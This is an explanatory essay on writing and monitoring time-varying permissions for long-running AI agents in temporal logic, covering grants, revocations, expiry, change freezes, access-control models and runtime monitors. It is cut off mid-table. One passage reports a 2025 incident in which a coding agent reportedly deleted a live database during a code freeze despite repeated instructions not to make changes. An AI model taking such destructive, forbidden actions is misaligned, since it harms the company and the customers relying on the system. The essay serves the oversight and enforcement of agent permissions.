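# Specifying and monitoring time-varying permissions for long-running AI agents

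## Permissions that begin, lapse and return

A time-varying permission depends on the time or on earlier events, so its holder may be allowed to do something on Monday but not on Thursday. Such permissions are common in workplaces. A contractor's badge opens the door until the contract ends, and a nurse may open the drug cabinet only while on shift. AI agents are programs in which a trained model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. They also need time-varying permissions when they work for weeks at a time, because people grant, withdraw, pause and restore authority over that period.

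Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how facts must follow one another in time. A rule in temporal logic has an exact meaning, so a program can check it against the record of an agent's actions, even while the agent is still working. Whether this is enough to govern a long-running agent depends partly on the logic and partly on practical matters, such as whether people can say what they want and whether the program reaches a verdict before the agent acts.

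### A maintenance agent and its database

Suppose a company runs a maintenance agent for 90 days. The agent may write to the production database, which live customers depend on, after a manager grants permission. The permission lasts until the manager revokes it or seven days have passed. The agent may not write during a freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Let *g* stand for a grant, *r* for a revocation, *f* for the start of a freeze, *e* for its end and *w* for a write.

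Software companies commonly freeze changes to their code, and agents have broken these freezes. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry.

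Ten steps from the maintenance agent's first two weeks might look like this. Each event counts from the step at which it occurs.

| Step | Day | Event | May the agent write? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *w* | No | There is no grant yet |
| 2 | 2 | *g* | Yes | The grant takes effect |
| 3 | 3 | *w* | Yes | The grant is one day old |
| 4 | 4 | *f* | No | The freeze begins |
| 5 | 5 | *w* | No | The freeze continues |
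| 6 | 6 | *e* | Yes | The freeze is over and the grant is four days old |
| 7 | 7 | *w* | Yes | The grant is five days old |
| 8 | 10 | *w* | No | The grant ran out on day 9 |
| 9 | 11 | *g* | Yes | A new grant takes effect |
| 10 | 12 | *r* | No | The manager has revoked the grant |

The agent breaks the rule three times, at steps 1, 5 and 8. The table also shows how a permission can change. A grant puts it in force (steps 2 and 9). A suspension pauses it (step 4), and a restoration puts it back in force (step 6). A lapse ends it, either by revocation (step 10) or by expiry (day 9). No letter marks the expiry, and nobody did anything on day 9. The write at step 8 is unlawful, unlike the one at step 7, only because the permission had expired by then.

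Several of the answers depend on choices that the English wording does not settle. The answers at steps 6 and 7 are "yes" only if the permission returns by itself when the freeze ends. A cautious manager might have meant that a freeze cancels every outstanding grant, in which case both answers become "no" and the write at step 7 is a fourth violation. The answer at step 8 is "no" only if the seven days keep running during the freeze. If the clock stops for those two days, the grant lasts until day 11 and the write at step 8 is permitted.

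These ten steps leave out cases that could easily arise in 90 days. A second grant might come while the first is still in force, and it may be unclear whether the seven days restart. Two freezes might overlap, so that it is unclear whether one *e* ends both. Two managers might issue a grant and a revocation on the same step. A large write might begin on day 3 and still be running when the freeze starts on day 4. A competent employee could ask about these cases as they came up, but a checking program needs rules for them beforehand.

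### Rules, traces and monitors

Deontic logic studies what follows from words like "may" and "must". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists the permissible, the impermissible and the obligatory among its basic notions. A permission means that the agent may take an action, a prohibition means that it must not, and an obligation means that it must. In the usual treatment, each notion can be used to define the others. For example, an action is obligatory exactly when omitting it is impermissible.

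An agent can break a prohibition by acting and an obligation by failing to act, but it can't break a permission by leaving it unused. If the manager grants write access and the agent writes nothing all week, there is no violation to report. A program therefore checks a permission by looking for writes at steps where no permission is in force. Obligations are harder to check. If the company adds that someone must eventually lift every freeze, no single step ever shows a breach, because someone could still lift the freeze later.

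The program reads a trace, which is the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far, each labelled with the propositions true at that step. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about one step, like each of the five letters in the example. A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a rule is violated, satisfied or still undecided. Enforcement also blocks, replaces or delays actions that would break the rule. At step 5, a monitor alone reports the violation only after the data have changed. An enforcement program could refuse the write, redirect it to a test copy of the database, or hold it until the freeze ends on day 6.

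*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, uses a similar division for agents built on large language models. In its pipeline, specification turns human requirements into a formal property, verification checks the agent's plan against that property before, during or after execution, and enforcement intervenes when the check fails.

### Why a fixed allowlist is not enough

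The simplest control on an agent is an allowlist, a list of actions the agent may take. A program checks each proposed action against the list. This works well for many purposes, but it cannot represent the maintenance agent's permission. In the table, the agent proposes the same action on the same database at steps 3 and 5, but the action is permitted only at step 3. A check whose only input is the proposed action has to return the same answer both times. Putting *w* on the list allows the three unlawful writes, and leaving it off blocks the two lawful ones.

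Having someone edit the list, adding *w* at each grant and removing it at each revocation or freeze, works only until a freeze ends. In the histories *g, f, e*; *g, f, r, e*; and *f, e*, the list is identical immediately before *e*, since *w* is not on it. After *e*, however, the agent should have its permission back only in the first history. The list alone doesn't determine whether to restore *w*, so whoever edits it must also remember whether a grant is still outstanding underneath the freeze, and on what day the manager gave it.

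Many software services issue access tokens with an expiry date. These can enforce the seven-day limit but not the freeze. The example requires a check whose input includes the history, or an adequate summary of it.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

Arthur Prior invented tense logic, a logic for reasoning about histories, largely to work on old philosophical puzzles about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. Pnueli (1977) brought the approach to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that start and finish, and defined correctness as a relation between input and output. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and whose correctness depends on how they keep responding. In this respect,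 an agent on a 90-day assignment is more like an operating system than a calculation.

Pnueli treated a run of a program as a sequence of states and used two operators, G for "henceforth always" and F for "it will be". The formula G(*p* → F*q*) means that whenever *p* is true, *q* is true at that step or a later one. If *p* is a user's request and *q* is the system granting it, the formula means that every request is eventually granted. Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew from this work, and the operators below are those that matter for permissions. In the short traces, a dash marks a step at which none of the five letters is true, and each trace is a complete run.

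*Always p* holds at a step if *p* is true at that step and at every later one. "Always no write" holds at the start of the trace *f*, –, *e*. It fails at the start of *f*, *w*, *e*, because the second step is a write, and no later step can change that.

*Eventually p* holds if *p* is true now or at some later step. For example, *eventually e* holds at the start of *f*, –, *e* but fails at the start of *f*, –, –.

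*p until q* holds if *q* comes true now or later and *p* is true at every step before that. Let *g* be a grant, *w* a write, and – a step with neither. "No write until *g*" holds at the start of –, –, *g*, *w*. It fails on –, –, –, even though the agent wrote nothing, because *until* requires the grant to arrive at some point.

*Weak until* drops that requirement, so *p* may also stay true to the end. The rule "no write, weak until *g*" holds on –, –, –. A manager who says "don't write until I tell you" nearly always means this, because an agent that never receives a grant and never writes has done nothing wrong.

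The formula *p since q* holds at the current step if *q* was true at that step or an earlier one, and *p* has been true at every later step up to and including the current one. For example, on the trace *g*, *w*, *r*, *w*, *g* (grant, write, revocation, write, grant), "no revocation since a grant" holds at steps 1 and 2, fails at steps 3 and 4, and holds again at step 5, matching a permission that begins, lapses and returns. *Since* suits permissions because whether the agent may write now depends on what has already happened.

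In his paper, Pnueli used only future operators, although the tense logic behind it also had past ones, and he set aside quantitative questions such as whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. The seven-day limit is also quantitative. "No revocation since a grant" is still true at step 8 of the maintenance agent's trace, even though the grant is eight days old. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time bounds to the operators, so a formula can require a grant within the last seven days.

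### Access control that changes during use

Security researchers reached the same problem through practical work. Access control governs who may use which files and functions, and its basic model is a matrix that records each user's rights over each object. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu note that, in the classical view, a right in the matrix allows repeated access until someone explicitly revokes it, and the system checks the right before access begins but not while it continues.

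The first time-varying permissions followed the calendar. *An Access Control Model Supporting Periodicity Constraints and Temporal Reasoning* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1998) described authorisations that start automatically in set intervals and end when the intervals expire. *TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) extended the idea to roles, which are bundles of permissions that go with a job. In temporal role-based access control, each role is either enabled or disabled at any moment, and users can activate only enabled roles. A part-time role might be enabled on working days between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Triggers link one role to another. In the paper's hospital example, enabling the role of doctor on night duty also enables the role of nurse on night duty, and the trainee nurse's role is enabled two hours after the day nurse's. A security officer can override these rules with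 a request at run time, for instance to shut out a user who has just done something dangerous.

This scheme can represent the maintenance agent's permissions with two helper roles, "granted" and "frozen". When "frozen" becomes disabled while "granted" is still enabled, a trigger re-enables the writer role. The "granted" role therefore keeps a record of the permission during the freeze, which the edited allowlist did not.

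When two managers act at once, the model applies the action with higher priority, and if priorities are equal, disabling beats enabling. Bertino and colleagues chose this as the most conservative option for security. The plain *since* operator gives the opposite result. If *g* and *r* fall on the same step, "no revocation since a grant" holds, because *since* places no condition on the step of the grant. Both rules are valid, but moving a policy from one notation to the other without accounting for this difference changes the policy.

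Park and Sandhu's own model, published in 2004 and known as UCON, for usage control, deals with the large write that is still going when the freeze begins. It separates a decision made before use from decisions made during use. For a subject *s*, an object *o* and a right *r* (here any right, such as reading or writing, and not a revocation), the rule for ongoing checks is

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

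where ATT stands for the current attributes of the subject or object and onA is the test that must stay true throughout. When the test fails, the system stops the use midway. The attributes can change as a result of use, as when a prepaid balance runs down. UCON also has conditions, facts about the surroundings such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack, and a freeze is naturally a condition. Under the classical scheme a write that starts on day 3 runs to its end. Under UCON it stops on day 4.

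Park and Sandhu use "obligation" only for something a user must do before or during a particular use, such as accepting a licence, and leave out duties that fall due afterwards. They also remark that ongoing authorisation was rarely implemented at the time. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, later restated UCON in an extension of Leslie Lamport's temporal logic of actions.

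In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) cites UCON as a foundation and argues that static permissions are "poorly matched" to systems whose circumstances change while they act. In Shajari's example, a trading agent can no longer trade without human approval once the market becomes too volatile, although nobody has altered the agent or its credentials. The agent can later regain this authority. The tests so far cover one simulated trading setting.

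*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on state accumulated in earlier interactions, whether or not the agents run continuously. Only 72 deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. The survey found ways to grant and check a permission, but hardly any to withdraw one while the agent is working, let it expire with age, or establish afterwards whether an action rested on authority that was still in force. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed.

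Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates. They counted papers rather than products, and expiring tokens are common in commercial software whether or not researchers write about them. They also ran fifteen further rounds of searches for counter-evidence, aimed at governance, formal verification and related subjects, which enlarged the collection more than fourfold but raised the share of governance work only from about a sixth to about a third. They did find exceptions, including a protocol under which a subordinate agent's authority expires within a fixed period once the agent that delegated it stops signalling that it is still running.

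Dantas and colleagues found a related weakness in enforcement. Runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, and it cut unsafe actions by 65 percent in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The maintenance agent's last write that depends on the grant can come almost seven days after the grant, with a freeze and any number of other actions in between.

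## Writing the rules in temporal logic

Under the maintenance agent's rule, whether a write is allowed depends on a grant that may be days old and on every revocation and freeze since then. The easiest way to formalize the rule is to start with grants and revocations, test the formula on a short trace, and then add the seven-day limit and the freezes. The formulas use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

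### Grants and revocations

The agent may write only if a manager has granted permission and nobody has revoked it since:

always (*w* → (¬*r* since *g*))

This is the past form of the rule, because it makes each write depend on earlier steps. The future form uses only operators that look ahead:

(¬*w* weak-until *g*) ∧ always ((*r* ∧ ¬*g*) → (¬*w* weak-until *g*))

The opening clause bans writing from the start of the trace until a grant arrives. The "always" clause bans it again from each revocation until the next grant.

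In Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), each step of a trace is a set of propositions, so a grant and a revocation can occur at the same step, as they do in the trace below.

| Step | Events | Past form: does "¬*r* since *g*" hold? | Future form: is a ban in force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *w* | No | Yes, from the start | Violation |
| 2 | *g* | Yes | No | |
| 3 | *w* | Yes | No | Lawful write |
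| 4 | *r* | No | Yes, from this step | |
| 5 | *w* | No | Yes | Violation |
| 6 | *g* and *r* | Yes | No, the grant ends it | |
| 7 | *w* | Yes | No | Lawful write |

At step 6 the past form allows writing, because *since* places no condition on the step of the grant. The future form also allows it, because the grant ends the old ban and makes *r* ∧ ¬*g* false, so no new ban starts.

The two forms agree on every trace because any given write breaks both or neither. If no grant occurs at or before the write, it breaks the past form and the opening ban of the future form. Otherwise, it breaks the past form exactly when a revocation came after the latest such grant and no later than the write. That revocation also starts a ban that no grant has ended by the time of the write, so the write breaks the future form too. Without such a revocation, the latest grant has ended every earlier ban and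 no new ban has started, so the write breaks neither form.

A company may prefer the revocation to take precedence, as it does in the role-based model of Bertino and colleagues. Replacing *g* with *g* ∧ ¬*r* throughout both formulas has this effect and makes the write at step 7 a violation.

The two forms are guaranteed to agree only when evaluated from the first step. On the trace *g*, *w*, the past form is true at step 2 because the grant came at step 1. The future form is false there because the agent writes at step 2 and no grant comes at or after that step. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, call this weaker relation initial equivalence. It is enough for a rule that covers a whole assignment, but not for safely swapping one form for the other inside a larger formula.

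Theorems by Kamp and Gabbay imply that every LTL formula with past operators has an initially equivalent formula without them. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that the translation can be much longer, using a rule that any step matching the first step on *n* chosen facts must also match it on one further fact. The formula for this rule grows in proportion to *n* with past operators, but at least as fast as 2ⁿ without them. Past operators don't make verification harder in theory, as the title of Markey's *Past is for Free* (2004) suggests. They are also more convenient for permissions, because the agent may write now exactly when "¬*r* since *g*" is true at the current step.

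### Why the future form needs weak until

Suppose someone writes the future form with *until* in place of *weak until*. The clause for revocations becomes

always ((*r* ∧ ¬*g*) → (¬*w* until *g*))

A manager revokes the permission on day 80, the agent stops writing, and the assignment ends on day 90 without another grant. The agent has obeyed, but the run violates the formula because *until* requires its right-hand side to come true eventually. The formula therefore requires a new grant after every revocation, and its opening clause requires a first grant, but only a manager can issue these grants. The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the two versions give the same result on any trace with at least one grant and a later grant after each revocation.

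*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies LTL to agents built on language models. One of its sample rules for a customer-service agent is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." This rule also needs *weak until*, since the customer may abandon the order. The paper's grammar includes *until* but has no symbol for *weak until*, so anyone formalising the rule would have to express it with other operators. According to Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, *p* weak-until *q* is equivalent to (always *p*) ∨ (*p* until *q*).

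### Expiry and freezes

The seven-day limit needs metric temporal logic, in which each step carries a time as well as a set of propositions. Putting a bound on *since* gives

always (*w* → (¬*r* since[0,7) *g*))

The bound [0,7) means the grant must be at least zero and less than seven days old. The round bracket excludes seven, so a grant from day 2 no longer supports a write on day 9. With a square bracket, [0,7], a write on day 9 would still be lawful.

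This formula settles one of the cases the English rule left open. If a manager issues a second grant while the first is still in force, the seven days restart, because any grant that is recent enough satisfies the formula. To keep the original deadline, the company would need to distinguish renewals from first grants, for instance with a separate letter.

A freeze is in force if one has started and none has ended since, which is ¬*e* since *f*. The write is lawful only if this is false:

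always (*w* → ((¬*r* since[0,7) *g*) ∧ ¬(¬*e* since *f*)))

Applied to the five writes in the agent's first two weeks, the formula finds the same three violations as before.

| Step | Day | Unrevoked grant less than seven days old? | Freeze in force? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes, one day old | No | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes, three days old | Yes | No |
| 7 | 7 | Yes, five days old | No | Yes |
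| 8 | 10 | No, eight days old | No | No |

The freeze clause also has consequences that a manager might not expect. If two freezes overlap, a single *e* ends both. If *f* and *e* fall on the same step, the freeze stays in force until the next *e*, because *since* ignores an end that coincides with the start. This behavior is cautious for freezes but permissive for grants, because a grant also stays in force if its end falls on the same step as its start. The seven days keep running during a freeze because the bound measures calendar time from the grant. Pausing the count during freezes would require adding up separate stretches of time, which a bound on *since* does not do.

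### Two meanings of restoration

In the formula above, a grant survives a freeze. The freeze blocks writing for as long as it lasts, and when it ends the old grant revives, provided it has not expired. For the cautious manager's version, in which a freeze cancels every outstanding grant, the formula treats the start of a freeze like a revocation:

always (*w* → (((¬*r* ∧ ¬*f*) since[0,7) *g*) ∧ ¬(¬*e* since *f*)))

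The two formulas give different results on the trace *g*, *f*, *e*, *w* when all four steps fall in the same week. The write is lawful under the revival formula, but it violates the cancellation formula because a freeze has started since the only grant.

The cancellation formula lets a manager issue the new grant while the freeze is still on, and the grant takes effect when the freeze ends. Adding ¬*e* to the conditions inside *since*, which makes them ¬*r* ∧ ¬*f* ∧ ¬*e*, rules this out. The table shows whether each version permits the final write in three traces.

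| Trace | Old grant revives | Freeze cancels earlier grants | Only a grant after the freeze counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*, *f*, *e*, *w* | Lawful | Violation | Violation |
| *f*, *g*, *e*, *w* | Lawful | Lawful | Violation |
| *g*, *f*, *e*, *g*, *w* | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

All three versions still need the clause ¬(¬*e* since *f*). Without it, a grant issued during a freeze would let the agent write immediately.

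### Templates for rules that switch on and off

Few people could write these formulas from scratch without practice. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Writing this rule in LTL takes five nested *until* operators. To make such rules easier to write, the paper provides a catalogue of patterns, each with translations into several formal languages.

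A pattern describes what must happen. *Absence* means that something never occurs, *universality* that it always holds, and *existence* that it occurs at least once. *Bounded existence* limits how often it occurs. *Precedence* means that one thing must come before another, and *response* that one must follow another. Two chain patterns extend precedence and response to sequences of events. The user combines a pattern with a scope, which is the part of the trace where the pattern applies. The table shows the absence of writes under each of the five scopes, using the formulas from Specification Patterns. The last column gives the number of specifications with each scope, whatever their pattern, in a survey by Dwyer and colleagues.

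| Scope | Formula for "no write" | Effect on the agent | Number in survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globally | always ¬*w* | It never writes | 438 |
| Before *g* | (eventually *g*) → (¬*w* until *g*) | It doesn't write before the first grant, if a grant ever comes | 8 |
| After *r* | always (*r* → always ¬*w*) | It never writes again once a manager has revoked its permission | 25 |
| Between *f* and *e* | always ((*f* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ eventually *e*) → (¬*w* until *e*)) | It doesn't write during a freeze that ends | 29 |
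| After *f* until *e* | always ((*f* ∧ ¬*e*) → (¬*w* weak-until *e*)) | It doesn't write during a freeze, whether or not the freeze ends | 11 |

The future form at the start of this section consists of two of these templates. Its first clause is "*g* precedes *w*, globally", and its second is "absence of *w*, after *r* until *g*".

Choosing the wrong scope can leave the agent unrestricted. "No write before *g*" is too weak a rule for a first grant, because it is true of any run in which no grant ever comes. An agent that never receives permission can therefore write every day without violating it. The precedence template forbids those writes. Similarly, if a freeze starts and never ends, the "between" formula allows writes throughout, whereas "after-until" forbids them. Suspensions and revocations should nearly always use "after-until", because when one starts, nobody can be sure it will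 end.

A template's scope includes the step that opens it and excludes the step that closes it, which matches the convention that each event counts from the step at which it occurs. When *f* and *e* occur at the same step, no freeze starts under the "after-until" formula, but one starts under ¬(¬*e* since *f*) and lasts until the next *e*. The past form matches the template if it is written as ¬(¬*e* since (*f* ∧ ¬*e*)). Dwyer and colleagues point out that two events cannot coincide in formalisms based on single events, so this difference doesn't arise there.

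Bounded existence is also easy to misapply. A company might use it to allow at most two writes per grant, but the published formula counts how often *w* becomes true, so writes on consecutive steps count as one. An agent could write a hundred times in a row and still be allowed a second run of writes.

Bryndin (2010), in *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, found that the catalogue's informal definitions are ambiguous when a start or end event repeats. Suppose the company requires a backup (*b*) between the start (*f*) and end (*e*) of every freeze, and the trace is *f*, *b*, *f*, *e*. The catalogue's diagram suggests measuring the interval from the first *f*, in which case it contains a backup. But the LTL template begins an interval at every *f*, and the interval from the second *f* contains no backup, so the trace violates the formula. Bryndin redefined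 the scope to match the formula.

For the survey, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. The systems ranged from hardware and communication protocols to avionics and databases. Of the 555, 511 (92 percent) matched a pattern. Response was the most common pattern, with 245, followed by universality with 119 and absence with 85. These three made up about four-fifths of the collection.

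Most of the specifications applied to the whole run, and only 11 used "after-until", the scope that suits permissions best. But more than half of the absence specifications, which express prohibitions, had a limited scope, and nine of the 11 "after-until" specifications were absences. So when people did write rules that switch on and off, these were often prohibitions, like the maintenance agent's.

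Scoped rules may be uncommon partly because they were hard to write. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students limited the scope of 5 percent of the 165 specifications they wrote before the catalogue existed and 33 percent of the 139 they wrote afterwards. These people knew the catalogue unusually well and may have been looking for uses for it, so the increase is little evidence of what ordinary users would do. The collection was also not a random sample, and it dates from long before anyone was writing rules for AI agents. It is good evidence that a few templates cover most of what verification researchers wanted to check, but weaker evidence that they would cover a company's permissions.

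### Many agents, managers and databases

So far, the letter *g* has stood for any grant. If the company has 20 agents, 200 databases and 5 managers, recording who granted what to whom requires 20,000 letters, and grants for a database created next week have no letters yet. First-order temporal logic replaces the letters with predicates such as grant(*m*, *a*, *d*), meaning that manager *m* grants agent *a* access to database *d*. It also has the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is").

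A rule needs variables when it must match particular things across steps, such as a specific grant with a specific database. Some rules that mention an amount or a person don't need them. For example, Alamdari and colleagues' rule forbids processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. Because the threshold is fixed, "a transaction above $10,000 occurs" can be a single proposition, provided each authorisation can be tied to the right transaction.

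With several managers, the rule about revocation splits in two. In the stricter version, a revocation by any manager ends the permission:

always ∀*a* ∀*d* (write(*a*, *d*) → ((¬∃*n* revoke(*n*, *a*, *d*)) since[0,7) (∃*m* grant(*m*, *a*, *d*))))

Moving the quantifier over managers to the outside changes the policy:

always ∀*a* ∀*d* (write(*a*, *d*) → ∃*m* ((¬revoke(*m*, *a*, *d*)) since[0,7) grant(*m*, *a*, *d*)))

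Under this formula, only the manager who issued a grant can revoke it. Suppose Ana grants access, Ben revokes it, and the agent then writes. The write violates the stricter formula, which lets any manager revoke a grant, but not this one, because Ana hasn't revoked her own grant. Both policies are reasonable, and the English phrase "unless a manager revokes it" could mean either.

Basin's slides *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic* give a similar example from an institute that publishes reports. Someone must approve each report no more than ten days before publication, and that person must be the author's manager. One way to formalise this is

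always ∀*p* ∀*x* (publish(*p*, *x*) → ∃*m* (true since[0,10] (approve(*m*, *x*) ∧ manager(*m*, *p*))))

The expression "true since[0,10] …" means "at some point in the last ten days". Because manager(*m*, *p*) is inside it, the formula checks who managed the author on the day of the approval. Placing it outside would make the formula check the manager on the day of publication, which gives a different answer if the author has moved to another department in between.

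*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for monitoring formulas in this logic. The method allows negation, quantifiers over infinite domains, and any nesting of past operators with time-limited future operators. The tool MonPoly checks such formulas both on stored logs and as events occur, according to *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues).

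### A fresh start after a freeze

In the strictest version of restoration, only a grant made after the freeze ends counts. The formula enforces this by adding conditions inside *since*. That is easy when the rule looks back at one kind of event, but a rule for write access might also require a recent backup, a passed test and a second manager's approval. If all of these must happen again after a freeze, every past operator in the formula has to change.

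Laroussinie and colleagues study an operator that does this in one move. They write it N, for "now" or "from now on", and N*p* means that *p* holds when the current step is treated as the first step of the trace. Their example is an alarm that should ring only if there has been a problem:

always (alarm → (true since problem))

The alarm has a reset button, and the rule should start over after each reset. The formula "always (reset → always (alarm → (true since problem)))" doesn't achieve this, because a problem from before the reset can still justify an alarm after it. Putting N before the inner *always* fixes this by excluding everything before the reset.

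For the maintenance agent, leaving out the time limit, the corresponding clause is

always (*e* → N always (*w* → (¬*r* since *g*)))

On the trace *g*, *f*, *e*, *w*, the clause applies as if *e* were the first step. There is no grant at or after *e*, so the write is a violation. The original rule has to stay in force alongside this clause because the clause places no restriction on the agent before the end of the first freeze, and because N discards prohibitions as well as grants. If the company bars an agent from writing after a security incident, N alone would remove the incident from consideration at the end of the next freeze.

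N does not increase what the logic can express, since every formula that uses it has an initially equivalent formula in plain LTL. It can make formulas exponentially shorter than past operators alone can, but it also makes verification harder. Checking every possible run of a system model takes memory polynomial in the formula's length for LTL with or without past operators, but exponential in the worst case with N. Laroussinie and colleagues show that a single N inside a single *always* is enough to cause this, and the clause above has that form. Checking one given run takes much less computation. For a run consisting of a finite beginning followed by a loop, they give an algorithm whose running time is quadratic in the formula's length and linear in the length of the run's description. N can therefore make it much harder to prove in advance that an agent can never break the rule, but auditing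 what the agent did remains practical.

### Duties that lapse with the permission

Permissions often come with duties. Suppose the agent must verify the database at some point after each write, and let *v* stand for a verification. The rule is a response pattern, always (*w* → eventually *v*). If a manager revokes the agent's access before it has run the check, the agent can no longer carry out its duty, and the company may want to drop it. For a duty this simple, plain LTL is enough:

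always (*w* → eventually (*v* ∨ *r*))

For a longer duty, such as a backup followed by a test and then a report, the author would have to add an exit at every stage. Hardware engineers have the same difficulty with circuits, because a reset signal from one module can interrupt a process on another. Armoni, Bustan and colleagues (2003), in *Resets vs. Aborts in Linear Temporal Logic*, compare two operators that chip designers use for it. Intel's language ForSpec has "accept *r* in *p*", and IBM's Sugar 2.0 has "*p* abort on *r*". Both mean that the check of *p* stops when *r* arrives and counts as a success, unless *p* has already failed. With ForSpec's operator, the agent's duty becomes

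always (*w* → accept *r* in (eventually *v*))

Placing *accept* outside *always*, as in "accept *r* in always (*w* → eventually *v*)", makes the first revocation end the whole check, including for writes under later grants. In the complete run *g*, *w*, *v*, *r*, *g*, *w*, the agent never verifies its last write. This violates the formula with *accept* inside *always*, but not the one with *accept* outside. For the same reason, the ban on unauthorised writes must stay outside the scope of *accept*, or a revocation would switch off the rule that enforces it.

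The two languages differ over when a formula has failed. In Sugar 2.0, it fails as soon as no continuation of the trace could satisfy it. In ForSpec, it fails only when step-by-step evaluation reaches a contradiction. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the difference with a duty that nobody could fulfil. Suppose a badly written policy requires the agent, after each write, to reach a step at which a log both exists and does not exist. The agent writes, and a manager revokes its permission one step later. Under ForSpec's reset semantics, the revocation cancels the duty and the run passes. Under Sugar's abort semantics, the run has failed at the write, because the duty was already impossible.

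Abort semantics seems more principled, since two formulas with the same meaning always get the same result, but it takes far more computation. Armoni and colleagues prove that adding either operator leaves LTL's expressive power unchanged. A formula with resets translates into an automaton (a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace) whose size is proportional to the formula's length, just as in plain LTL. With aborts, each level of nesting can add another exponential. For a formula of length *n*, the bound is 2ⁿ states with one abort and 2 to the power 2ⁿ with one abort inside another. If *n* is 10, the first bound is 1,024 states and the second is a number with 309 digits. These are worst cases, but Armoni and colleagues prove that no translation can avoid them in general.

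Eisner and colleagues show that reset semantics also has a simple interpretation. They define a "weak view" of a trace that stops early, in which a formula holds if nothing has yet gone wrong. They prove that cutting the trace at the signal and taking this view gives the same results as ForSpec's operator. This is close to what a manager would probably mean when an agent's permission lapses in the middle of a duty: the agent is responsible for anything it had already done wrong, but not for anything it still had to do.

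## What temporal logic cannot say, or says badly

Every formula so far describes the steps of a single trace. Some of a company's requirements for a permission are not properties of any single trace. Others are, but LTL either cannot express them or expresses them in a form that is hard to maintain.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Suppose a manager grants write access and the agent writes nothing for the next three steps. The trace is *g*, –, –, –. It would look the same if the database's gateway were misconfigured to refuse every write. The maintenance agent's formulas can be used to detect unauthorized writes, but they cannot show that the agent can write when it has permission. This might matter to a company if the agent has to repair the database at night, when nobody is around to fix the gateway.

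Branching-time logic can state that an option exists. In computation tree logic (CTL), each moment has several possible futures, and a formula can refer to every path or to some path. With "next" meaning "at the following step", the requirement is

on every path, always (permission in force → on some path, next *w*)

No LTL formula is equivalent to the requirement that an agent have the option to make an authorised write. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. Every run of a gateway that refuses everything is also a possible run of one that accepts authorised writes, since the agent may choose not to write. The refusing gateway therefore satisfies every LTL formula that the accepting one satisfies, even though only the accepting one offers the option.

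Graf (1984) proved that linear-time and branching-time logic are incomparable, meaning that each can express a property the other cannot, so CTL is not simply the stronger logic. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes Normative Temporal Logic, a version of CTL for norms that replaces "every path" and "some path" with operators for obligation and permission.

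A monitor receives only the path the agent took, so it cannot check a CTL formula by watching. Someone has to verify a model of the gateway beforehand or test the gateway itself. A harmless trial write after each grant would be enough, because the trace would then show whether the agent could write.

### Exceptions and duties after a breach

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori 2014) objects more generally that LTL misrepresents norms, using a fictional privacy act based on Australian law. Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order. Section 2 excuses illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it. Section 3 forbids collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

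Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

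To write the act in LTL, Governatori translates "forbidden" as "always not". Deontic logic usually defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "permitted" becomes "not always not", which is the same as "eventually". Section 3 then becomes two formulas:

(always ¬personal) → (always ¬medical)

(eventually personal) → (eventually medical)

The organisation's conduct satisfies both. The first is true because its "if" part is false, and the second because the organisation collected both kinds of information. The formula for sections 1 and 2 is also true, since the destruction followed the collection. The run counts as compliant because the illegal collection of personal information has taken the place of a permission to collect it.

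Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", and ordinary LTL can sort every run correctly without an operator for permission:

| Class of run | Formula |
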